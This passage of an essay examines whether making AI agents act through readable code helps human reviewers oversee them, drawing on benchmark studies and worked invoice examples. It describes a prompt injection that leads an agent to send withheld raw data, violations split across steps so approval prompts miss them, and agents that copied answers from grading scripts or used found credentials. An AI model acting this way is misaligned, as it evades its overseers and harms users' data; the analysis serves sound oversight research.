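# Whether requiring AI agents to act through readable code helps people oversee their intentions

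## Agents, tool calls and what a reviewer is asked to judge

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Agents now read and delete files, send email, query company databases and make payments, and a mistake in any of these can be hard to undo. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, who decides whether an action may go ahead or checks it afterwards. Often the reviewer is the user who set the task. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents and found that four relied at least some of the time on approval prompts, messages that ask a person to allow or refuse a pending action.

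The form of an agent's action determines what a reviewer sees. An agent can send requests one at a time, each in a fixed format, or write a short program that makes the requests when it runs. Some people think requiring programs would help oversight, because a person can read a program before it runs and would see a harmful plan in it. The question matters more as more people use agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and, in a smaller follow-up, 59% did in April 2026. Designers seem to choose between the two forms mostly for cost, speed and accuracy, so any effect on oversight is a side effect.

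### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. In a typical turn, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the history so far, and the model replies with an action. The harness parses the action, shows an approval prompt if its rules require one, runs the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model proposes no further action. Reviewers therefore see what the harness displays and, later, what it has saved.

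A tool call is a single structured request to use one tool with given arguments, usually in the data format JSON. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema that lists the parameters it accepts. Suppose a user wants an agent to send invoices to an auditor. Two tool calls might look like this:

```
{"tool": "list_files", "arguments": {"folder": "invoices"}}
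{"tool": "send_file", "arguments": {"file": "march.csv", "to": "auditor"}}
```

The model writes the second line only after the harness has returned the result of the first. (A model can also issue several calls at once, provided none of them needs another's result.)

A code action is a program that the agent writes and runs as its action, an approach that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 under the name CodeAct. When the harness offers the tools as functions for the program to call, the arrangement goes by the name of programmatic tool calling. The same errand becomes:

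```
for f in list_files(folder="invoices"):
    send_file(file=f, to="auditor")
```

These two lines send every file in the folder without going back to the model in between. Someone who reviews tool calls sees a separate request for each file, with a name such as "march.csv". A reviewer reading the program instead sees the rule that every file goes to the auditor, but not how many files there are or what they contain.

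Programs of this kind usually run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a system whose sandbox denies the program direct access to the network and the file system, stops it after a set time and caps the number of tool calls it can make. Tool calls can still have effects outside the sandbox. For example, a call to send_file sends a real file. The system therefore checks each call against the caller's permissions before it lets the request out.

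### What is hard to see in each form

A single tool call is easy to read, although people sometimes contrast opaque tool calls with readable code. It has a name and a short list of labelled arguments. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show the user those arguments before sending the call, log tool use for later audit and let a human refuse the call. Dunkel, who advocates having agents write programs instead, lists the loss of this simplicity among the drawbacks. Ordinary software can validate and approve a single call against its schema without running anything. Inspecting a program requires analysing its code, and approval screens designed for one tool per request are no longer suitable.

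A log of tool calls can be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a record showing that an agent queried a database but omitting both the query and the data returned. That is a defect of the harness, though, and a harness that stored programs without their results would have much the same defect.

The main difficulty in judging tool calls is that permitted calls can combine into something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Partway through, a vendor's note containing hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved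 the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the call would give the auditor the raw data the user meant to withhold. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events, whereas a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the call and its arguments. A full log contains the evidence of a cumulative violation, but it lists events in chronological order, so the reviewer has to work out which earlier steps bear on the present one. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) makes a similar, more general complaint, describing an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories and execution traces.

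Tool calls and programs also overlap. Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, and a single call to it can start a program of any length. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. Whether the reviewer is shown everything that is about to run therefore matters more than whether the action counts as a call or a program.

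### When the reviewer looks, and for what

People can oversee an agent by approving an action beforehand, watching it happen, or auditing it afterward. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did all three, and that their oversight began earlier, when they configured the agent and planned with it. One kind of oversight cannot replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later step, and that a question asked after an irreversible action is only a notification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so approval has to concentrate on the risky and irreversible steps.

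The claim about readable code concerns the first of these moments. A stored program may well help an auditor reconstruct an incident later, but that is a separate benefit and doesn't prevent the incident.

A coding agent writes code as its product, which a developer reviews before adding it to a project. Along the way, the agent also takes actions, such as running commands or reading files, whose effects may never appear in the product. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These habits are self-reported, but they suggest that skill and care in reading code as a product do not automatically carry over to reading code as an action.

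A reviewer may be looking for an accidental fault, an action that someone else has planted, or a harmful aim of the agent's own. Attackers usually plant actions through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The model receives the hidden text in the same stream as the user's request and may follow it, using the agent's tools for the attacker's purpose.

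Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, divides the causes slightly differently in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It splits accidents into honest mistakes, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, and overeager behaviour, as when an agent uses a credential it happened to find to get the job done. Overeager behaviour fits the word "accident" a little awkwardly, since the agent chose the step, though it meant no harm. The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see misaligned models of this kind in practice. Most research on permissions has a similar emphasis. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six have no stated threat model, and most of the others guard against an agent that attackers have misled or that has made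 a mistake. Evidence about reviewers will therefore mostly concern faults and planted actions, even where the interest is in an agent's intentions.

### How to score a reviewer

The detection rate is the share of harmful or faulty items that reviewers find. The unsafe approval rate is the share of rule-breaking actions that they allow. The two add up to 100% if every refusal counts as a detection. They may not if detection is recorded separately, because a reviewer can notice a problem and approve the action anyway, or refuse it for an irrelevant reason. The approval rate for legitimate actions is the share of harmless requests that reviewers allow, and decision time is how long they take on each request.

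Reviewers are well calibrated if they are right as often as they expect to be. Hossain and colleagues measure calibration with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all decisions, where *p* is the reviewer's stated confidence of being right, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. One who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way.

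None of these numbers is enough on its own. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of which break a rule. A reviewer who refuses all 100 has a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero and spends no time on review, but he also blocks the 90 legitimate actions, which makes the agent useless. A second reviewer approves everything and is right 90 times out of 100, but she catches none of the violations. A third refuses 8 of the 10 bad actions and approves 85 of the 90 good ones. She is the only useful reviewer of the three, even though her unsafe approval rate is 20%, far worse than the first reviewer's.

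### The claim, link by link

At its strongest, the case for readable code runs as follows. An agent that has to write its work as a program must set down the steps, and the data that passes between them, in one text before any of it takes effect. The invoice case would then come to the reviewer in roughly this shape:

```
rows = read_table("invoices")
save(rows, "report.csv")
send_file("report.csv", to="auditor")
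```

Here the cumulative violation is close to a local one, because the raw rows, the file and the recipient appear on three adjacent lines. A user who remembers asking for totals only can refuse in time to prevent it. Some evidence also suggests that people push back more on a whole plan than on its pieces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This evidence is weak, since people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm, and permission requests are mostly routine.

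Others have stated the general idea more boldly. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, describe code as "executable, inspectable, and stateful", and *NormCode* (2025) offers a semi-formal language meant to make an agent's planning "auditable by construction". Both claims are related to, but different from, the claim that ordinary code helps people oversee an agent. Fu and colleagues use "inspectable" chiefly to mean that the harness can read and store the intermediate steps, which doesn't guarantee that a person will understand them. NormCode, unlike ordinary Python, is a language built for auditing.

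The claim holds only if the program contains the plan. In the invoice case, the agent received the vendor's note partway through the task. A program written before then could not have included the diverted step, and one written afterwards would expose it only if it included both the copying and the sending. If the agent had written one program to build report.csv and another to send it, a reviewer of the second would have been no better able to judge the agent's intentions than a reviewer of a single tool call.

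The reviewer must then read the program before approving it and recognise the harm. This takes knowledge that the program may not contain. The three lines above, for example, don't show that the user wanted only totals.

The success rates of these three links multiply. If, to use invented figures, 90% of harmful plans appeared whole in the program, and reviewers properly read 60% of those and recognised the harm in 70% of what they read, they would stop 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, of the harmful plans. No experiment seems to have shown reviewers the same harmful plans as both code and tool calls, which would help establish the real percentage for code and whether it is higher than for tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models on the same tasks in both forms, but it scored whether the models made the right calls and involved no human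 reviewers. The evidence on each link is mostly indirect and comes from studies of people who approve single calls, review code for defects or read machine-written programs.

The last step is to infer the agent's intention from the harm, where intention means roughly the goal that explains why it chose the action. A reviewer can stop a harmful action without this step, and Anthropic remarks that the defence is to block the action whatever its cause. Overseeing intentions does require it, and the text of an action may be a poor guide. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) notes that a record of tool calls doesn't show whether an agent sent an email because the user endorsed it or because the agent inferred a wish from indirect evidence. In an incident from Anthropic's own log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a software project. The agent listed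 the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. If the agent had written these steps as a program, a reviewer could have seen that shared branches were about to be deleted. But an agent that was overeager, mistaken, following an attacker's instructions or bent on sabotage could have written the same program.

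## How agents act through code and what it does to their performance

Few people would adopt a rule that agents must act through programs if it made the agents much worse at their work. Researchers have compared the two forms of action since 2024, and the results have shifted as models have changed. The results also depend on what kind of code the agent may write, which varies considerably between systems.

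### One cycle of a CodeAct agent

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which an agent acts on its surroundings only by running Python code. Earlier systems had also generated programs, for instance to control robots or solve maths problems. Most wrote a single program per task, which counted as a failure if it didn't work the first time. A CodeAct agent can run a few lines, check the result and then write the next few.

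The cycle begins with a prompt. The paper's example prompt tells the model that it has an interactive Python session, that it should put its code between a pair of marker tags and that it may install extra software packages. It also tells the model to attempt fewer things at a time instead of putting too much code in one block. Suppose a user asks for the total of the March invoices. The model might write:

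```
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("invoices/march.csv")
print(df["amount"].sum())
```

The harness finds the tags, runs the lines and sends back whatever they print. In this case the file has no column named "amount", so Python stops with an error, and the harness passes the error message to the model as its next input. The model responds with a program that only lists the column names. It learns that the right one is "amount_eur" and tries again:

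```
print(df["amount_eur"].sum())
```

This time the harness returns a number, and the model gives the user the answer in ordinary prose. The corrected program is a single line because the Python session still has the table stored as `df`. Someone who saw only that line could not tell which file the data came from.

### Programmatic tool calling

A CodeAct agent can use any Python it likes. Programmatic tool calling is narrower. The developer picks the tools, and the functions that stand for them are typed, meaning that their definitions state what kind of value each argument must be:

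```
def query_database(sql: str) -> list:
    """Run a query on the invoice database and return the rows."""
```

If the user wants to know which five suppliers billed the most in March, the model can write one program that fetches the rows, adds them up and prints the result:

```
rows = query_database(sql="SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices WHERE month = 3")
totals = {}
for r in rows:
    totals[r["supplier"]] = totals.get(r["supplier"], 0) + r["amount"]
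print(sorted(totals.items(), key=lambda t: t[1], reverse=True)[:5])
```

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, describes what happens next. The program starts in a sandbox and pauses when it reaches query_database. The developer's application receives a request containing the tool's name, its arguments and a label that identifies the program making the call. The application runs the query and returns the rows, and the program resumes. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error instead. The loop adds up the totals inside the sandbox, so only the printed output, five suppliers and their totals, enters the model's context, which is the text the model reads each time the harness calls it. With ordinary tool calls, every row of the table would have entered the context.

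OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same arrangement in JavaScript. Its sandbox has no direct network access and no general file system. It also keeps no JavaScript state between programs, so a program can't rely on a variable like df from an earlier one. On both platforms, developers specify whether each tool can be called directly, from programs, or both.

### The original comparison

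Wang and colleagues ran 17 models on two sets of tasks and had each model act in code, in JSON and in a plain-text format. One set, from an existing test of tool use called API-Bank, required only one tool call per task, so code's loops and variables could not help. To put a meeting in a calendar, for example, the model wrote the same tool name, description and time as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text. No format had a consistent advantage on these single calls. Code gave the best result for 8 of the 17 models, but the highest score, 82.7%, came from a version of GPT-4 using JSON. The same model scored 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the developers of commercial models had trained them specifically on JSON.

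The other set, M³ToolEval, has 82 tasks that Wang and colleagues put together in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. Most need several calls to several tools, and the agent had at most ten turns. Here code had the best or joint best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with code, compared with 7.6 or 7.7 with the other formats. These results fit the paper's headline claim of up to 20% more success with up to 30% fewer actions. Many of the smaller open models solved almost nothing in any format.

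The rules of this comparison favoured code. The instructions limited JSON and text agents to one tool at a time, while code agents could call any number of tools in one program. Current models can issue several independent JSON calls in one turn, which removes part of that disadvantage.

### The same question with newer models

Patel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of code and JSON on recent models. They tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In the code version, each model wrote a Python script that called typed functions. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. The table gives the percentage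 of correct tasks for eight of the models, on the main set and on a smaller set of chained calls.

| Model | Main set, JSON | Main set, code | Chained, JSON | Chained, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
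| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points on the main set because of the same trivial error. Despite an instruction in the prompt to use real line breaks, they wrote a backslash followed by the letter n, and Python rejected any script longer than one line. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which doesn't have the fault, so Patel and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the models with and without it as older and newer generations.

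These three models pull code's average below JSON's. Over all 14 models, code averages 77.0% and JSON 78.6%, but over the other 11, code leads by 82.3% to 78.0%. The harness also ended each task after running one script. A CodeAct agent would have seen the syntax error and might well have fixed it on the next turn.

The gains may also overstate the benefit of code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.8% with code, about what the much older GPT-4o scored with JSON, so its 10.6-point gain partly reflects its own poor score with JSON. Individual scores have a margin of error of about four or five points, so the one- or two-point gains of some Claude models could be noise.

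The chained set has 52 tasks, each with 2 to 20 calls in which later calls depend on earlier ones. Compared with JSON, code raised the scores of six models, lowered those of seven and left one unchanged. The paper states that all five Anthropic models matched or beat their JSON scores in every test, but its results show Claude Haiku 4.5 losing 15 points on this set. Code scored 18.8 points higher than JSON on chains of 12 or more calls, although only ten tasks had more than 12. It was also faster for 13 of the 14 models, often taking about half the time.

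When the calls were independent, code and JSON differed mainly on tasks that needed a great many of them. On 32 tasks that needed between 7 and 48 calls, most models scored 100% either way. Patel and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on longer lists. It made every required call in JSON on lists of up to 70 but failed every task with 100. It could make all 100 calls using code, since a loop is no longer for 100 items than for 10. GPT-5.6 Sol also made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit does not apply to every model.

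Patel and colleagues also tested how well models pick the right functions out of 128, most of them irrelevant. They report that code "holds stable" while JSON loses 2.3 points on average. But code started much lower in this test. Averaged over the 14 models, JSON still led by about 81% to 78% with all 128 functions present.

A more serious limitation is that the tools were stubs, dummy functions that return the arguments they receive, so the scripts ran without live results. One chained task asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. In the example script, the model calls the circumference function, ignores what it returns, works out 2 × π × 7 in Python and passes 43.98 to the next function. It could do this because it knew the formula, but no model could have filled in a customer's balance or the contents of a file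 this way. In most of the work people use agents for, returned values affect later calls, and Patel and colleagues accept that their results may not transfer to such settings.

### Tests with working tools

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with tools that did work. One set of 174 tasks takes place in a simulated software company, where the agent uses chat, file storage and project software and has to get information from simulated coworkers. The other has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Programmatic tool calling scored 3.5 points higher than direct calls in the software company. It scored 1.5 points lower on the professional tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. It used fewer tokens throughout, with savings between 15% and 57% depending on the model and the tasks. (A token is a word or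 part of a word, and providers charge by the token.)

Programs also failed more often. In the software company, 65% ran successfully, compared with 93% of direct calls. Mak and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to coordinate several calls and handle failures within one program. The agents evidently recovered from most of these failures, since their final scores didn't suffer.

The programs in this study were small. A typical one made about two tool calls, and a typical task took about nine programs. The agents could have set down their plan in one text before acting, as the case for readable code assumes, but they mostly worked in short steps, much as the CodeAct prompt recommends. A reviewer would have received the plan in pieces, as with tool calls, though the pieces would have been fewer and larger.

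Agents performed best with a plain shell, in which they could type any command the computer accepts. The shell beat programmatic tool calling by 21 points in the software company and by 8 on the professional tasks. Shell commands are also code, so "acting through code" covers both the strongest arrangement in the study and one that did little better than ordinary calls. During development, however, agents used the shell's freedom to copy answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and to read their coworkers' files instead of talking to them, until the researchers blocked both routes. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate it, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools.

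Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, came closest to testing an outright requirement to act through code. They restricted two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to a single tool that runs code, and tested each on self-contained computations and on changes to existing software. In all four combinations, success rates stayed within three points of those with the normal tools. Costs fell by 25% for Claude Code on computations and by 20% for Codex on software changes, but did not differ significantly in the other two combinations. Editing files was awkward because Claude Code had to write a Python script for every edit, so it had to produce more text as the amount of editing grew.

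Acting through code also carries a security risk. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared ordinary and code-writing agents on ten real tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) summarises the results by saying that the code-writing agents used fewer tokens and less time but had a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker could interfere.

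### Why companies adopted it

Companies adopted code actions because they expected them to be cheaper and more reliable. In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because they were trained on code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. Cloudflare's software turns each available tool into a function in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool that runs the code the model writes. The code runs in a sandbox that has no internet access of its own, and access keys stay outside the sandbox so the code can't leak them. Cloudflare credits CodeAct as the inspiration and still labels the feature experimental in its documentation.

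Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* followed in November 2025 and argued for code mostly because it uses fewer tokens. In its example, a user wants a meeting transcript from Google Drive attached to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript from the first call and then writes it all out again in the next. For a two-hour meeting this can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes when copying. The definitions of all the connected tools also take up context. If the agent writes code instead, it opens only the definitions it needs, and the transcript passes from one function to the other inside the sandbox. Anthropic puts the reduction in tokens at 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000.

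That figure comes from one example with a long document and many tools. Anthropic's current documentation reports smaller savings. On a project-management test with 75 tools, using programs cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy, and customers typically save 20% to 40% on requests with 10 to 49 tools. On a customer-service test where each turn needs only one or two calls, using programs left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more, because the savings on a short task are too small to cover the fixed cost of starting the sandbox and writing the script.

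OpenAI added programmatic tool calling with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and also presents it as a way to coordinate related calls and process large results. These announcements barely mention oversight. The closest is *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same short title, in which Carey writes that the code "acts as a compact plan". But Carey is discussing how to save space in the model's context, not how to show the plan to a person.

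### The price of a requirement, and what is still unmeasured

With recent models, requiring programs instead of direct tool calls seems to lower success rates little or not at all, and it saves money on tasks with many calls or bulky results. A developer has to run or rent a secure sandbox and pays slightly more for short tasks. Some models will do badly because of details as small as a line break, so anyone imposing the rule should test the particular model first. But if the agent would otherwise have had a shell, limiting it to programs over a fixed list of tools could lower its success rate by 20 points on some kinds of work.

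A strict requirement may also be hard to enforce on existing platforms. Anthropic provides a setting that guides the model towards calling a tool from code, but developers cannot force it to do so. Anthropic's tools for operating a browser or a desktop accept only direct calls. OpenAI lets developers restrict supported types of tool to calls from code.

None of these studies measured oversight. Yang and colleagues switched off the approval prompts so that their agents could run unattended. Mak and colleagues suggest that companies compare the forms on their own work "with permissions and human review held constant", which is a sensible way to isolate performance but would not show how the forms affect reviewers. Fu and colleagues think highly of code as a medium for agents, but they list human oversight of safety-critical actions among the open problems.

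In their product guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly advise against using code where approval matters. OpenAI recommends calling tools directly by default for actions that change data or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary", and Anthropic says programs are a poor fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls. Neither company cites an experiment with reviewers, but both evidently see a risk that an agent running a program will continue past the point where a person would have stepped in.

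## What a program shows a reviewer and what it leaves out

The case for readable code rests on the assumption that a reviewer will find the harmful plan in the program. One small task, written in both forms, shows how far that assumption holds. The task is adapted from Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, and the tool names and code are illustrative.

### One errand in two forms

As before, the user wants the auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note to put the full invoice rows in the report. Here the job is to reconcile March's invoices with the company's payments. If the agent acts through tool calls, the harness receives five requests, one after another:

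```
1  read_note   {"supplier": "Norfield"}
2  read_table  {"name": "invoices_march"}
3  read_table  {"name": "payments_march"}
4  write_file  {"path": "report.csv", "rows_from": "invoices_march"}
5  send_file   {"path": "report.csv", "to": "auditor"}
```

Calls 1 to 4 only read data or write to the agent's own working folder, so the harness allows them. Call 5 sends a file outside the company, so the harness pauses and shows the user the prompt "Send report.csv to auditor?" The user knows the auditor and expects a report to go out, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

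Now suppose the agent has to act through code. It reads the note in an earlier step, as before, and then writes one program for the rest of the job:

```
 1  invoices = read_table("invoices_march")
 2  payments = read_table("payments_march")
 3  paid = {p["invoice_id"]: p["amount"] for p in payments}
 4  unmatched = []
 5  for row in invoices:
 6      if paid.get(row["id"]) != row["amount"]:
 7          unmatched.append(row["id"])
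 8  totals = {"billed": sum(r["amount"] for r in invoices), "unmatched": len(unmatched)}
 9  write_file("report.csv", invoices)
10  send_file("report.csv", to="auditor")
```

Lines 3 to 7 list the invoices that have no matching payment, and line 8 works out the totals the user wanted. Line 9 then saves the invoices instead of the totals, and line 10 sends the file. The harness shows the user all ten lines before it runs any of them. At the moment of approval, the user can see the following:

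| | Prompt for call 5 | Program |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, the file name and the recipient | Yes | Yes, line 10 |
| That the file holds raw invoice rows | No | Yes, line 9 |
| That the agent worked out totals and left them out | No | Yes, lines 8 to 10 |
| How many rows there are and what they contain | No | No |
| The supplier's note | No | No |
| The user's instruction to send totals only | No | No |

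The program contains only a little evidence that it is wrong. A correct version would differ only in having `totals` instead of `invoices` on line 9. An attentive programmer might also notice that nothing uses `totals` after line 8. In both cases, the user has to remember the instruction unless the harness prints it beside the request, as Hossain and colleagues' approval screen does.

The table's comparison slightly favors the program, because it sets ten lines against a single step. If the harness had shown the user a log of calls 1 to 4 along with the prompt, the words "rows_from": "invoices_march" would have revealed the same thing, and in time, because no data leaves the company before call 5. Being able to review the program before it runs matters more when an early step is itself harmful. If the agent had begun by posting the invoice table to a folder it shares with suppliers, a prompt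 at the fifth call would have come too late, while a reviewer of the program could have refused before the first line ran.

### What the program adds

Variable names help a reviewer follow data from its source to its destination. In the invoice program, a reviewer can follow the name `invoices` from the table on line 1 to the file on line 9. In the list of calls, the reviewer has to match table names across requests, and then file names. This is easy with five calls but much harder with fifty, most of them unrelated to the file.

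A loop shows a reviewer in one place what the agent will do to every item, including items it hasn't reached yet. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a program that makes seven visits to different parts of an interface and checks each time that it has reached the right place before going on. If the agent did the same work through tool calls, the reviewer would see at least seven separate requests. They would have to infer that the agent was following one procedure, and wouldn't learn how it meant to handle the seventh visit until it got there.

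A program's clearest advantage over a log is that it includes the branches that didn't run. In another example from *OpenGCUA*, the agent has drafted an email reply. Its program copies the draft from the screen, compares it with a saved version and clicks Send only if the two match. Otherwise it reports the mismatch. They matched in the recorded run, so a log would show the click but not what the agent would have done with a faulty draft. The program shows both outcomes, and it would show a harmful branch too. If an agent sent raw rows to the auditor only in months with more than 50 unmatched invoices, its log would look innocent most of the time, but the condition would be in its program every month.

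All of this helps prevent harm only if the harness waits for the complete program before running it. Most do, but some can start early to save time. Pydantic's *Code Mode*, the documentation for a Python toolkit for building agents, describes an optional "eager" setting that runs each finished statement while the model is still writing the next. Checks on the whole program happen only after the model has finished, so they can't stop lines that have already run. A second option starts selected calls before the program reaches them, so it can make a call in a branch the program never takes, or one that appears only in a comment. Pydantic tells developers to use this option only for tools that are safe to run early, but even a lookup sends its arguments to whoever runs the service, and cancelling the call doesn't take them back.

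### What the program leaves out

Some of what a reviewer needs doesn't exist yet when the program is ready. Nobody can tell from line 1 whether the table has 12 rows or 12,000, or whether they include bank details. The recipient in line 10 is at least spelled out. Agents often look such things up:

```
contact = find_contact(role="auditor")
send_file("report.csv", to=contact["email"])
```

A reviewer who approves these lines approves whatever address the contact list holds when the program runs. The program looks the same even if an attacker has changed that address.

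The program also leaves out the code inside the functions it calls. Suppose the last two lines of the invoice program were a single call, `publish_report(invoices, totals)`. The function receives both the rows and the totals, and a reviewer would have to read its code to learn which of them reach the auditor. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real command with this problem. Programmers type `make clean` to delete old build files, but the command does whatever a file called the Makefile specifies. It deletes a folder of temporary files in one project, and the source code and the project's whole history in another.

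Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Automated approvers that judged from text mostly treated the two alike. With Claude Code's automatic approver, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced this to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the same model read the files that the command referred to and predicted their effects, harm fell to 3.9%, though it still blocked just as many harmless twins. These approvers were models. A person might do better or worse, but one who sees only the command has no more information than the approvers that judged from text. She can open a Makefile and read it, if she thinks to, but in about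 a quarter of these tasks the harmful code was in a compiled binary, which she couldn't read.

Tool calls have the same gap, since a reviewer can't see inside `send_file` whichever way the agent calls it. Programs can widen the gap, as they can also import libraries and run scripts. Limiting programs to a fixed list of tools narrows it again, because the developer at least chose those tools.

A program can also hand part of the work to another model:

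```
summary = ask_model("Prepare the March figures for the auditor.", invoices)
send_file(summary, to="auditor")
```

The reviewer sees the instruction but not the reply, which might be two totals or the entire table. One of the invoice rows might also contain hidden instructions for the second model. Arrangements like this are fairly common. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets programs pass tasks to subagents (agents that work for the main one) and turns the feature on by default whenever a developer has set up any subagents. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends building agents entirely from ordinary code that calls a model wherever a step needs judgement. Those judgements can trigger functions that make their own model calls, so the paper describes the structure of calls as "unfolded at runtime rather than fixed in advance". A reviewer could therefore read every line of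 such a program without knowing what it would do.

Finally, a program may depend on earlier ones. In Pydantic's toolkit, variables, imports and function definitions carry over from one program to the next within the same run. LangChain's interpreter keeps its data by default even from one turn of the conversation to the next. Cloudflare lets developers save a program that worked well so that the agent can run it again by name, in which case a reviewer of the new program sees only the name. (The application has to save the program. The model can't do so itself.)

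### The same errand in two programs

It takes very little for the advantage in the invoice example to disappear. Suppose the agent does its reconciling in one program, which ends by saving a file and printing the totals:

```
invoices = read_table("invoices_march")
payments = read_table("payments_march")
# ... match payments and work out totals, as before ...
write_file("report.csv", invoices)
print(totals)
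```

After looking at the totals, it writes another:

```
if file_exists("report.csv"):
    send_file("report.csv", to="auditor")
```

A reviewer has little reason to refuse the reconciling program, because copying a table into a working file is normal and the program sends nothing anywhere. The sending program shows the reviewer a file name and an approved recipient, as the prompt for call 5 did. Each program is acceptable by itself, and the violation is again spread over the history. A reviewer who suspects something can go back to the reconciling program and find the line that saved the rows. This is the same work as reading a log of tool calls, but with fewer, longer entries.

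An agent with nothing to hide may also divide its work this way. The agents Mak and colleagues tested mostly worked in short programs like these. A rule that the whole job must go into one program would be hard to follow for many tasks, because the agent has to read something and think about it before deciding what to do next. Anthropic says programs are a poor fit for this kind of work, where each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result.

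A harness can keep the link between a file and its source data that the split removes. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which data each file came from, and it treats a new file as possibly containing anything the agent read to make it. With that record, the prompt for the send could show that raw invoice rows went into report.csv. But the harness builds the record from its own observations, so it works just as well for tool calls as for programs.

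### What DADL gives up

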